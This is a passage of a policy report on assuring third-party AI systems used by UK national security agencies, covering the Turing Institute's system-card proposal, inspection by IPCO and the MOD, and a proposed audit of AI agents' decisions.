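Warrants and inspections give little information about whether a product works. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), published in January 2024 by the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, proposes a way to assess this. Powell and Oswald interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. They found three problems that stop national security bodies from deciding which AI from outside suppliers to use.

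- Government organisations often understand a product less well than the company selling it.
- Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep quiet about how their systems work.
- Nobody has clearly settled who should carry out which safety checks.

Powell and Oswald's main proposal is a "system card", a file that the supplier and the agency write together and update as the system changes. It covers the system's purpose and legal compliance, supply chain, performance, security and ethics. Reviewers then decide whether the evidence justifies using the system. Powell and Oswald also recommended guidance on what counts as good evidence, training for the reviewers and contract terms that make suppliers share information.

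The file would be especially useful for an agent. In the airport example, it could record how often the agent had flagged innocent people in tests and which kinds of internet application had caused it to make errors. IPCO's inspectors could compare this record with the agent's results in use. If the two differed, the inspectors would have reason to ask whether the agency's searches were still proportionate.

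The value of such a file depends on the people who read it, and Powell and Oswald's *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (2024), a shorter version for policymakers, warns that assurance can easily become "a rubber-stamping exercise". The paper builds on Bailo, GCHQ's process for managing machine-learning models, so at least one agency already had some of the necessary processes. It recommends trials on specific systems before wider use, and suggests worked examples that include autonomous agents for cyber defence.

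The proposal does not oblige any agency to adopt it, and its publication does not show that any has. If the agencies keep system cards, as the DAIC recommends to MOD teams, they could say so without revealing the cards' contents.

### Inspecting powers and inspecting systems

The MOD requires a risk assessment for each AI project, but no outside inspector checks it. The intelligence agencies do have an outside inspector, though it mainly checks how they use their powers. Each could add the other's safeguard to its own. Defence Intelligence comes closest to having both, because it must follow JSP 936 as part of the MOD and IPCO oversees its use of surveillance powers.

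A clear advantage of the agencies' system is that failures can become public. Martin reports that GCHQ could not account for thousands of memory sticks, discs and other storage devices, some of which may contain surveillance data. If only an internal audit had found this, it might have stayed secret. Publication did not bring a quick fix, however, as the underlying problems had been raised several years earlier. GCHQ says it has now acted on all of IPCO's recommendations.

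IPCO could test whether AI agents' actions fall outside the existing checks by tracing 30 cases in which an agent produced the first lead, from the original instruction to the final action. At every step, inspectors would record whether a person or the agent made the decision, what that person could see, and which legal check applied. If a person had properly considered every new intrusion and every alert to the police, the present law may be enough. If several cases had led to action at an airport without a person making any real decision since the original bulk warrant, Parliament would need to require one. IPCO could publish the totals without naming an agent or a target.

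The test would work only if the agencies' logs separate an AI agent's searches from an analyst's. Giving each AI agent a separate identity, as GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre advises, would make this possible.
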